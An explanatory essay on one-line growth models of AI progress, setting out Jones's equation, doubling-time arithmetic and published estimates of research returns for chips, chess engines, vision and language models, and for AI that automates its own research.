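# Simple models of research returns and doubling times in AI progress

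## Effort, difficulty and the pace of progress

Researchers who want to know how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve often use models that fit on one line. The models combine how much research goes on, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how much improvements in AI speed up further AI research. Economists developed the basic equation in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies, and AI forecasters have since borrowed it. Most of them want to know whether AI progress would slow down, hold its pace, or keep speeding up by itself if the stock of computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing.

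Research effort in AI has grown much faster than the pace of algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months). Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use growth rates for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that work out to about 3.7-fold a year for its spending on computing power since late 2022 and about 2.3-fold a year for its staff. The doubling time for efficiency is still measured in months, whereas three years of this growth would have cut it to weeks if doubling the effort doubled the pace. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch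 AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, and this includes kinds of improvement that the 8-month figure leaves out.

The 8-month figure does not show whether progress was steady, because Ho and Besiroglu's team fitted a curve with a constant rate of improvement, which would hide slow and fast stretches. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, think progress was uneven. They trace 72% of the gain they measure (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computing power) to a single switch from an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The exact share is unreliable, because their experiments were small and they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of computing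 power. Still, a few large jumps separated by long periods of small improvements could produce the same average rate.

That line may change when AI systems supply the research effort themselves. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that certainty. Each better machine may find improvements faster, but the remaining improvements may also be harder to find, or the work may have to wait for something the machine cannot provide. Whether an explosion follows depends on the relative size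 of these effects.

### Jones's equation

The equation that nearly everyone starts from goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Jones was objecting to a family of growth models in which more research always means a higher growth rate. The historical figures for industrialised countries did not bear this out, so he modified one of the models to fit them. The AI puzzle is much the same puzzle, at a far higher speed. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the equation is

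(1/A) · (dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach a given level of performance. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and dividing it by A gives the proportional growth rate, so the left side is 0.05 when A grows by 5% a year. E is research effort, which consists of people, AI labour and computing power for experiments. The constant θ converts units of effort into units of progress, and it affects how fast A grows but not the kind of growth.

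The remaining two parameters are exponents. The duplication parameter, λ, determines how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is ½, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The difficulty parameter, β, determines how the difficulty of further progress changes as A rises. If β is 1, a team that improved efficiency by 40% a year will manage only 20% a year once efficiency has doubled. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the first effect "stepping on toes" and the second "fishing out". Setting λ to 1 and β to 0 removes both effects and gives the older kind of model that Jones criticized.

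Two limitations make it unwise to rely too heavily on the equation. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill point out that forecasters now apply it to inputs that might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. It also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With an infinite number of researchers, the equation implies infinite progress within five minutes, although real experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

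### Steady progress from soaring effort

Suppose that efficiency grows at a constant proportional rate. The left side of Jones's equation then stays the same over time, so the right side must too, and this can only happen if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^(−β) falls. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to time, which gives

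λ · g_E = β · g_A, and therefore g_A = (λ/β) · g_E = r · g_E

Here g_A and g_E are the growth rates of efficiency and effort. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles on this steady path. For example, if effort doubles every year and r is 1.5, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, or once every 8 months.

Efficiency also returns to this path after a deviation. If it ran ahead for a while, A^(−β) would fall faster than E^λ rose, and growth would slow; if it lagged, growth would pick up. In this model, exponentially growing effort and steadily growing difficulty therefore produce a steady doubling time. We can't infer from a steady doubling time what would happen if effort stopped growing.

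Erdil and colleagues solve the equation exactly, and with effort held constant the solution gives the time it takes to get from A to 2A:

T = A^β · (2^β − 1) / (β · θ · E^λ)

For the next doubling, from 2A to 4A, only A^β changes in the formula, becoming 2^β times as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^β times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing, though it never stops or reaches a ceiling. In the invented case, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5. If effort is frozen when efficiency is doubling every 8 months, the next doubling takes about 9.6 months, and the three after it take about 13.5, 19 and 27 months. Together, the four doublings take almost six years, compared with under three if effort had kept growing.

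The value of r does not determine how sharp this slowdown is. A field with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 has the same r as one with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, and the two are indistinguishable on a steady path. But if effort is held constant, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last in the first field and 52% longer in the second. Estimating λ and β separately therefore requires a period in which the growth rate of effort changed.

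Even r is hard to estimate, because researchers must decide what counts as effort. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or all researchers worldwide who work on game-playing programs. A narrow count usually starts from a low base and so grows faster, which gives a lower r for the same gains. Ho and Whitfill describe the same problem in AI, where OpenAI uses ideas from universities whose work is not included in its own spending on staff and computing. Including the universities would probably raise the estimate of r. Published estimates range from about 0.3 for the American economy to above 1 for several kinds of software.

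### Three kinds of growth

Multiply both sides of Jones's equation by A, hold effort constant, and it becomes dA/dt = k · A^(1−β), where k gathers up everything that does not change. This is one member of a larger family,

dA/dt = k · A^p

in which p is the growth exponent. Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes: when A is 1% higher, it rises p per cent faster. (Ord and some others write r for this exponent, which invites confusion with λ/β.) The general rule for the family is that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, so everything depends on whether p is below 1, equal to it or above it.

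| Growth exponent p | Successive doubling times, if the first is 12 months | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 months and so on | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 months and so on | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on | Accelerating, with a singularity after about 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on | Accelerating, with a singularity after 24 months |

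In the mathematical sense used here, a "singularity" means that A passes every finite level in a finite time. With p at 2, successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. These times never add up to more than 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. An exponential curve often describes the start of a process well, such as an animal population spreading into new territory, but fails later when food runs short. An accelerating curve could likewise hold over a large range of A and then fail well before the date of the singularity. Ord also finds equations for growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity.

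Jones's equation with constant effort belongs in the top row of the table as long as β is above zero. For p to exceed 1, higher efficiency has to lead to more effort, as it would if AI systems did research. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay constant.

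The last condition matters when interpreting data. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, suppose increased investment makes effort double every six months instead of every year. Once the field has settled on its new path, efficiency doubles every 4 months instead of every 8. Someone who plotted only efficiency might conclude that AI had begun to improve itself, although in this example AI has done no research and the faster progress comes entirely from increased investment. When the money stops growing, the doubling time will lengthen again. Someone could just as easily make the reverse mistake and conclude from slowing progress that there is no feedback. AI systems might do a great deal of useful research and still not make up for rising difficulty, so progress would slow even though the feedback was real.

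### Yardsticks and doubling times

These models need a measure of A, and three are common. Algorithmic efficiency fits Jones's equation most directly. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The name "algorithmic efficiency" is a little misleading, since Epoch AI's newsletter credits much of the measured gain to better training data. Some of the rest may come from a few old inventions that help more as training runs get bigger, and that part of the gain would shrink if computing power stopped growing.

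Authors report such gains in different forms. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so a doubling time of 8 months is a factor of about 2.8 a year. Conversely, T is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. The 700-fold gain over seven years comes to about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling roughly every 9 months. Economists often give continuous growth rates, for which the yearly factor is e raised to the rate. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.1 for efficiency therefore means a threefold gain each year.

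A second yardstick is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour. The unit is easy to grasp, and because it is a length of time, it can meaningfully double.

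The third, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), needs more explanation. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, is informative only for a short while: early models get almost nothing right and later ones almost everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long scale. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and choose the values so that the formula

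score = σ(α · (C − D))

comes as close as possible to the scores that the models really got. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α measures how narrowly a benchmark's tasks cluster in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50%. The paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks and puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65; Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, which it keeps up to date, as the ECI.

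An ECI score can't meaningfully double, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary (the paper sets it at the difficulty of one particular benchmark) and only differences between scores are meaningful. In the paper's data, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the computing power used to train a model, so a fixed gain in points corresponds to multiplying compute or efficiency by a fixed factor. Steady exponential growth in efficiency therefore appears on the ECI as a constant number of points a year. Acceleration would appear as a rising number of points a year, whereas on the other two measures it would appear as a shrinking doubling time.

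Ho and Denain's team also fit a line between their scale and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with a fairly good fit (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). On that line, 0.19 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, which converts to a 7.6-fold longer horizon each year and a doubling time of 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives around 5 months and a footnote around 4, which is closer to this calculation. But the 0.55 points include the effect of ever larger training runs. The team estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have brought about 0.3 points a year (anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5), which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Even that slower figure comes from years in which laboratories kept adding researchers and computing power for experiments, so it doesn't measure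 what AI could do if every outside input were frozen.

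## Estimates from chips, chess, vision and language models

Researchers estimate r from how fast a technology improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew. If both grew steadily, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. If AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of efficiency let the same chips do twice as much of it, progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 1. Most estimates for software are above 1, but the one with the best data is slightly below, and few are precise enough to rule out a value on the other side of 1.

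### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It held for nearly half a century, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working-paper version of the study, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. That number grew by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density grew by 35% a year (both are continuous rates). Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since density doubled 21 or 22 times in those 43 years while research effort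 doubled just over four times.

The economists set λ to 1, which makes β about 0.2. That choice doesn't affect r. If λ were ¾, β would be 0.15 and r would still be 5. The estimate of r depends much more on whose research is counted. Firms like Intel came to do a lot of research that had little to do with Moore's law, so one version of the calculation weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. In that version, effort rises only eightfold and r is about 7. With a broader count, effort rises 26-fold and r is 4.6. With Intel alone, effort rises 347-fold and r falls to 2.6, because in 1971 Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

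Even the lowest of these values is far above the roughly 0.3 for the American economy, or the 0.14 that the study's figures imply for corn yields when only research on seeds counts. The values for chips are high even though the productivity of chip research fell quickly. Bloom and colleagues attribute that rapid fall to strong demand for better chips, which funded an enormous expansion of research that used up the easier ideas faster than in most other fields.

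The value of r depends on the unit of progress, so an r of 5 for chips doesn't mean that AI research would easily clear the threshold of 1. Engineers could just as well track the distance between transistors, which has to shrink by a factor of only 1.4 for density to double. On that measure, the same research would have an r of about 2.5. The threshold applies only when A is in units of research capacity, so that doubling A doubles the amount of research done. Transistor density isn't obviously such a unit, and neither are several of the measures that researchers use for software.

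### Chess engines

Chess programs are closer to AI research, and one of them, Stockfish, has unusually good records. It is open-source and among the strongest chess engines in the world. When its developers release an improvement, they estimate how much it adds to the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into efficiency by estimating how much extra computing time would have produced the same improvement. On their conversion, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 99 Elo points. They had 255 observations of efficiency from 2013 to 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests run per day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes to the engine.

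The resulting curve wobbles from one version to the next and leaps in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil's team therefore added random noise to Jones's equation, allowing for occasional large jumps, and looked for the values of λ and β that made the recorded history most likely. They found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is about 0.83. Repeating the fit on 100 artificial datasets that mimicked the original gave a standard error of 0.15. Chess probably has an r below 1, but the data don't rule out a higher one, because 1 is little more than one standard error above the estimate.

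Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in testing would have given a very different estimate of r, 2.4. Division fails here because Stockfish wasn't on a steady path. With the fitted r, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, and Stockfish improved nearly three times as fast. Some of the extra growth was probably luck (the neural network), and some may have come from easy improvements still available early in the project's life. Division counts all of it as a lasting return on effort. This matters because most estimates for AI come from division or similar methods.

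Unlike most datasets, the chess data can also be used to test whether effort influenced progress at all. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ is zero, so efficiency improves independently of effort. The model with effort fitted significantly better (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations and predicted the rest, the model with effort again did better, but only modestly, making the later data about 16 times as likely as the other model did. These results don't establish that effort caused the progress, because developers may run more tests when the engine seems to be on a promising track, so progress may partly drive effort. The team looked for an outside influence on testing that could separate the two effects but didn't find a suitable one.

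Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other software because the chess data are much better, and treats it as weak evidence against runaway progress. Its relevance to AI depends on how closely training a language model resembles tuning a chess engine like Stockfish. They share some features, such as constant testing of small changes, but Stockfish has a single clear goal and its tests need few resources.

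### Other kinds of software

For most software, the only data available is an average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil and colleagues used such averages for four fields. Two are part of AI, namely computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The other two, SAT solving and linear programming, are older branches of computing. SAT solvers search for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under a set of constraints.

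| Field | Years | Efficiency doubled every | r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

One average can't determine three unknown parameters, so the team used a Bayesian method. They began with a very loose guess about r, centred on 1 with a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, and then narrowed it using the one growth rate they had for each field. They measured effort by counting the different authors who published on the subject. The resulting intervals are much tighter than the original guess, but a single data point isn't enough to check whether Jones's equation describes the field.

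All four medians are above 1, as is the whole interval for SAT solvers. But SAT solvers also have the weakest data. Erdil's team derived the two-year doubling time from Moore's law and a sentence in another paper's abstract stating that better algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. The vision and reinforcement learning figures have a different weakness. They measure how much computing power or practice a system needs to learn, whereas the threshold of 1 strictly applies to how efficiently a finished system can do research.

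Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models in 2025, with published papers as the measure of effort. They put r at about 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision they got 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), somewhat lower than the figure from counting authors. The language model result is the most favourable of these to a software intelligence explosion, since it concerns the relevant technology and even the low end of its interval is just above 1. But some of the fitted values of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is sound even if neither parameter is. That is reasonable on a steady growth path but hard to verify.

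### An estimate from one company

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate, from OpenAI's growth alone, and it is simple enough to redo by hand. As continuous rates, the company's growth since late 2022 comes to about 1.3 a year for spending on computing power and 0.85 for staff. To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill need to know how much each contributes to research. They reason that in a competitive market a company divides its money between inputs according to what each one adds. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, so computing took 59% of the total. A more careful count, which leaves out staff who aren't in research and includes pay in shares, gives about 75%. They settle on a figure in the middle, close to two-thirds. Research effort then grew at a rate of

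⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

which is slightly more than threefold a year. Their rate for efficiency is 1.1 (threefold a year), so

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The exact split between computing and staff has little effect on r for language models, which is 0.99 with a computing share of 59% and 0.93 with a share of 75%. Using company inputs instead of papers has a larger effect, lowering r from nearly 2 to just under 1.

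The calculation also mixes two periods. The threefold gain comes from Ho and Besiroglu's study, which ends in 2023, whereas the OpenAI figures begin in late 2022. If efficiency has improved faster since 2023, 0.96 is too low.

### How fast does efficiency grow?

There are good reasons to suspect that it has. Ho and Besiroglu's team considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Laboratories now put much work into post-training, the later stages that teach a model skills such as reasoning through problems. Epoch AI's newsletter lists several more recent estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also find a threefold gain each year, with a 95% interval from twofold to 40-fold, but their data include some of the improvement from post-training. The newsletter's own best guess, which is meant to cover post-training fully, is tenfold a year,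 with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Aaron Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a median estimate of 16-fold, but all things considered he prefers 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

Part of the disagreement comes from method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Scher takes a more direct approach, picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it at different dates, and measuring how quickly the computing power they needed fell. This is the speed at which developers catch up with what others have already done, and it can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Developers who follow can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance for about 3% of its training compute.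 But distillation can't take the leading laboratory beyond its own best model. According to the newsletter, some of the studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very rapid progress, so distillation is at most part of the explanation.

Both methods can go badly wrong. Comparing single pairs of models may give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would grow 244-million-fold in a year. Statistical models avoid this problem, but they need assumptions of their own. One such model treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the model's estimate. In one paper, Ho and Denain's team got growth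 of sixfold, tenfold or 20-fold a year from the same collection of benchmark scores, depending on how they did the calculation.

Because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor, it is less sensitive to all this than it might seem. Going from threefold to tenfold raises the growth rate from 1.1 to 2.3, which roughly doubles r. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the correction should raise r "several-fold", which seems too much. OpenAI's inputs would imply the following for three of the estimates, using staff alone, computing power alone, or the combination above.

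| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and computing power | r, counting computing power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

At tenfold a year, r is well above 1 however one counts the inputs. At threefold, whether r exceeds 1 depends on how they are counted. The low end of the newsletter's own range, twofold a year, would give an r of about 0.6 with the combined inputs. So if the newer estimates are right, r as measured by this method is probably above 1, though the method itself may be wrong.

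### What should count as effort?

None of the three columns is clearly right. Counting staff leaves out computing power, which takes more than half of OpenAI's research budget, and the company's headcount includes people who do no research. The amount of computing power probably grew faster than spending on it, because chips get cheaper for the same performance, and using the amount instead would lower r. On the other hand, Erdil and colleagues warn that when an industry is already spending heavily, more money can push up prices, so that twice the spending doesn't buy twice the research.

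The numbers of papers and authors tend to grow more slowly than a leading company's budget, so using them to measure research input gives higher values of r. In the computer vision data, the growth rates imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year, compared with a little over threefold for OpenAI's combined inputs. But a paper count leaves out most of the people who train the largest models, and counts a paper that required thousands of chips the same as one that required a laptop.

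A count for one field also misses ideas from neighbouring fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network and came largely from computer vision research. The OpenAI figure similarly leaves out university research, so it is probably too low. But Ho and Whitfill mention that ideas from outside the big companies may not work on very large models, in which case leaving them out does less harm. These gaps are hard to fix because adding every vision paper to the count would bring in a lot of work unrelated to language models, and nobody has a good record of how much computing power universities used.

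For chips, Bloom and colleagues were less worried about ideas from other fields. Such ideas make research look more productive, so they can't explain a fall in productivity unless they became less important over time. This is a good defence of the claim that ideas got harder to find, but it helps less with estimating the size of r, which depends on how fast all the relevant effort grew.

### Why the data leave the question open

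A deeper problem, which more precise counts wouldn't solve, is that almost everything grew at once. Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly observations of American productivity growth, but the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that the data were worth only about three observations for separating λ from β. They couldn't even reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). The ratio of two growth rates measures the return to research only if the research effort caused the progress.

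In AI, the most obvious cause of software progress besides research effort is growth in computing power. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complicated algorithms. If so, the same researchers would have made less progress with a fixed stock of chips, and a value of r estimated while computing power was growing quickly would overstate what software research could do alone. Any gains that appear only in larger training runs would also inflate r.

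The short history of language models makes it difficult to correct for any of this. Stockfish's testing activity rose and fell, which allowed Erdil's team to estimate λ and β separately, whereas OpenAI's inputs have mostly risen. Ho and Whitfill have only an average growth rate for efficiency and must assume it was constant, although they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have sped it up. Data from a laboratory whose computing budget stopped growing for two years while its researchers kept working would be much more informative than data from another year of growth.

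### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill want

Laboratories are unlikely to do that voluntarily, so Ho and Whitfill argue that the best way forward is to run experiments. One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Past studies did not control which data or algorithms developers used, so their effects are hard to separate. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion somewhat less likely, although they add that AI systems might be able to improve data too, for example by filtering it or writing new practice problems.

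Another proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Random assignment would separate the effect of computing power from that of other inputs that rise with it. If the researchers with small budgets find nearly as many useful improvements as those with large ones, progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips. A further proposal is to test how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones, because researchers who can trust small tests need much less computing power.

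The closest published work is by Gundlach and colleagues, who trained models with old and new designs at several sizes and found that some of the gains grow with scale. This answers part of the question about small and large runs, but their runs were far smaller than those at the frontier, and they took their estimate of the contribution of training data from other research. Probably no laboratory has published a trial with random budgets, since Epoch AI was still suggesting in its newsletter in 2026 that someone study how a shortage of computing power affects software progress.

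Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would settle the matter. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies have. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI systems probably can't yet do all of AI research, so an experiment in the next year or two would show diminishing returns to their contributions. This could happen even if a later system that did all of the research would produce an explosion. The objection is strong against experiments that use AI agents as the researchers. It is weaker against a trial that gives human researchers randomly assigned computing budgets, because that would measure how much progress depends on chips, whether humans or AI systems do the research.

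## AI that does all the research

The easiest case to model is one in which AI has already replaced every human researcher. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine a company with such a system and a fixed amount of computing power. Progress can then come only from better software, which includes algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. If progress kept speeding up anyway, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. They put the probability of that at 30% to 60%, provided that people don't step in to stop it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden at the same research organisation, Forethought, simulates the process and estimates how many years of ordinary AI progress would fit into a single year.

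The scenario is deliberately simplified. The AI systems do everything from choosing research questions to training their successors, and nobody pauses to understand a new system, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks. The scenario also holds the number of chips fixed to show what software could do alone. In reality the company would probably keep buying chips, which would make progress faster than in either paper.

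Such a company could have a very large workforce. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate hundreds of thousands of copies for the systems of early 2025 and many millions within a few years. But these copies could do far less research than the same number of human experts. The first system able to replace researchers might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

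### The threshold

In Jones's equation, E is now the work of AI systems. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E and gathering the constants into k gives

dA/dt = k · A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β, so growth accelerates if 2^λ is larger than 2^β.

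Eth and Davidson explain this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers and that each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. If the number of papers needed doubles each time, progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

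Their definition of r differs a little from λ/β. They count how many times software doubles when the total of research effort to date doubles, rather than when current effort doubles. If effort grows exponentially, the total soon grows at the same rate, so the two definitions agree on a steady path.

### Just above the threshold

Even with r above 1, the acceleration can be very slow. The general rule for doubling times is that each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The following illustrative figures are invented, and assume that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

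| λ | r | First four doublings (months) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 6, 6.4, 6.9, 7.4 | 7% longer | 7 years | Never ends |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | The same | 5 years | Never ends |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 20 months |

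With an r of 1.2, the equation reaches a singularity after seven and a half years. With an r of 2, it does so after 20 months, and nearly all of that time passes during the first thousandfold gain. Early on, people would struggle to tell whether r was above or below the threshold. After one year, efficiency would have risen 4.2-fold with an r of 1.2 and 3.8-fold with an r of 0.8, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference.

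As with the slowdown under constant effort, r alone doesn't determine the speed. Here the speed depends on the gap between λ and β. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be about 3% shorter than the last and the singularity would be almost 15 years away.

Eth and Davidson's own examples are more dramatic because they leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Both examples start from a doubling time of one month. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that allowing for duplication would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth. With a λ of 0.3, for example, an r of 3 makes each doubling 13% shorter than the last instead of 37%.

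Progress below the threshold could still be fast for a while. In the example with an r of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that today's leading AI systems gain a similar amount each year from software and hardware together. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at today's rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. A company in that position would never have had an explosion in the technical sense, but that would probably not reassure its competitors and regulators much.

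### Converting smarter systems into more copies

Eth and Davidson define a doubling of software as any improvement that raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. The improvement can make each copy smarter or let it use less compute. They use this definition to estimate research capacity from data on how efficiently systems learn.

Some training gains are worth less than they seem under this definition. Suppose a better method lets a developer get the same performance from a model half the size. Each copy takes half as much computation to run. Training takes only a quarter as much, because the smaller model needs half the computation for each piece of data and half as much data. Training efficiency has doubled twice, but the number of copies the developer can run has doubled only once. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to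 about 1 when it considers only the efficiency of running a system. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to make finished models more efficient, such as storing their numbers less precisely.

Other training gains are worth more than they seem, because a company can spend them on a more capable system instead of a cheaper one. Forethought's main estimate includes this effect along with several others:

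| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision, 2012–2022 | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | about 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × ¾ | about 3 |
| Researchers get no new, larger scale of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

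The factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long image recognition took to double in efficiency. Epoch AI found nine months, while OpenAI found 16 months when it tracked a fixed level of performance. Forethought uses the slower figure because researchers may have been finding the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, and a fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales. The ¾ for experiments rests more on judgement.

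These adjustments almost cancel out, but small changes to any of them could move r across the threshold. If the factor for capability were 1.7, as in the small experiments, and everything else stayed the same, r would be about 1.0. With a factor of 2.5, it would be 1.5. The starting value for computer vision is also very uncertain.

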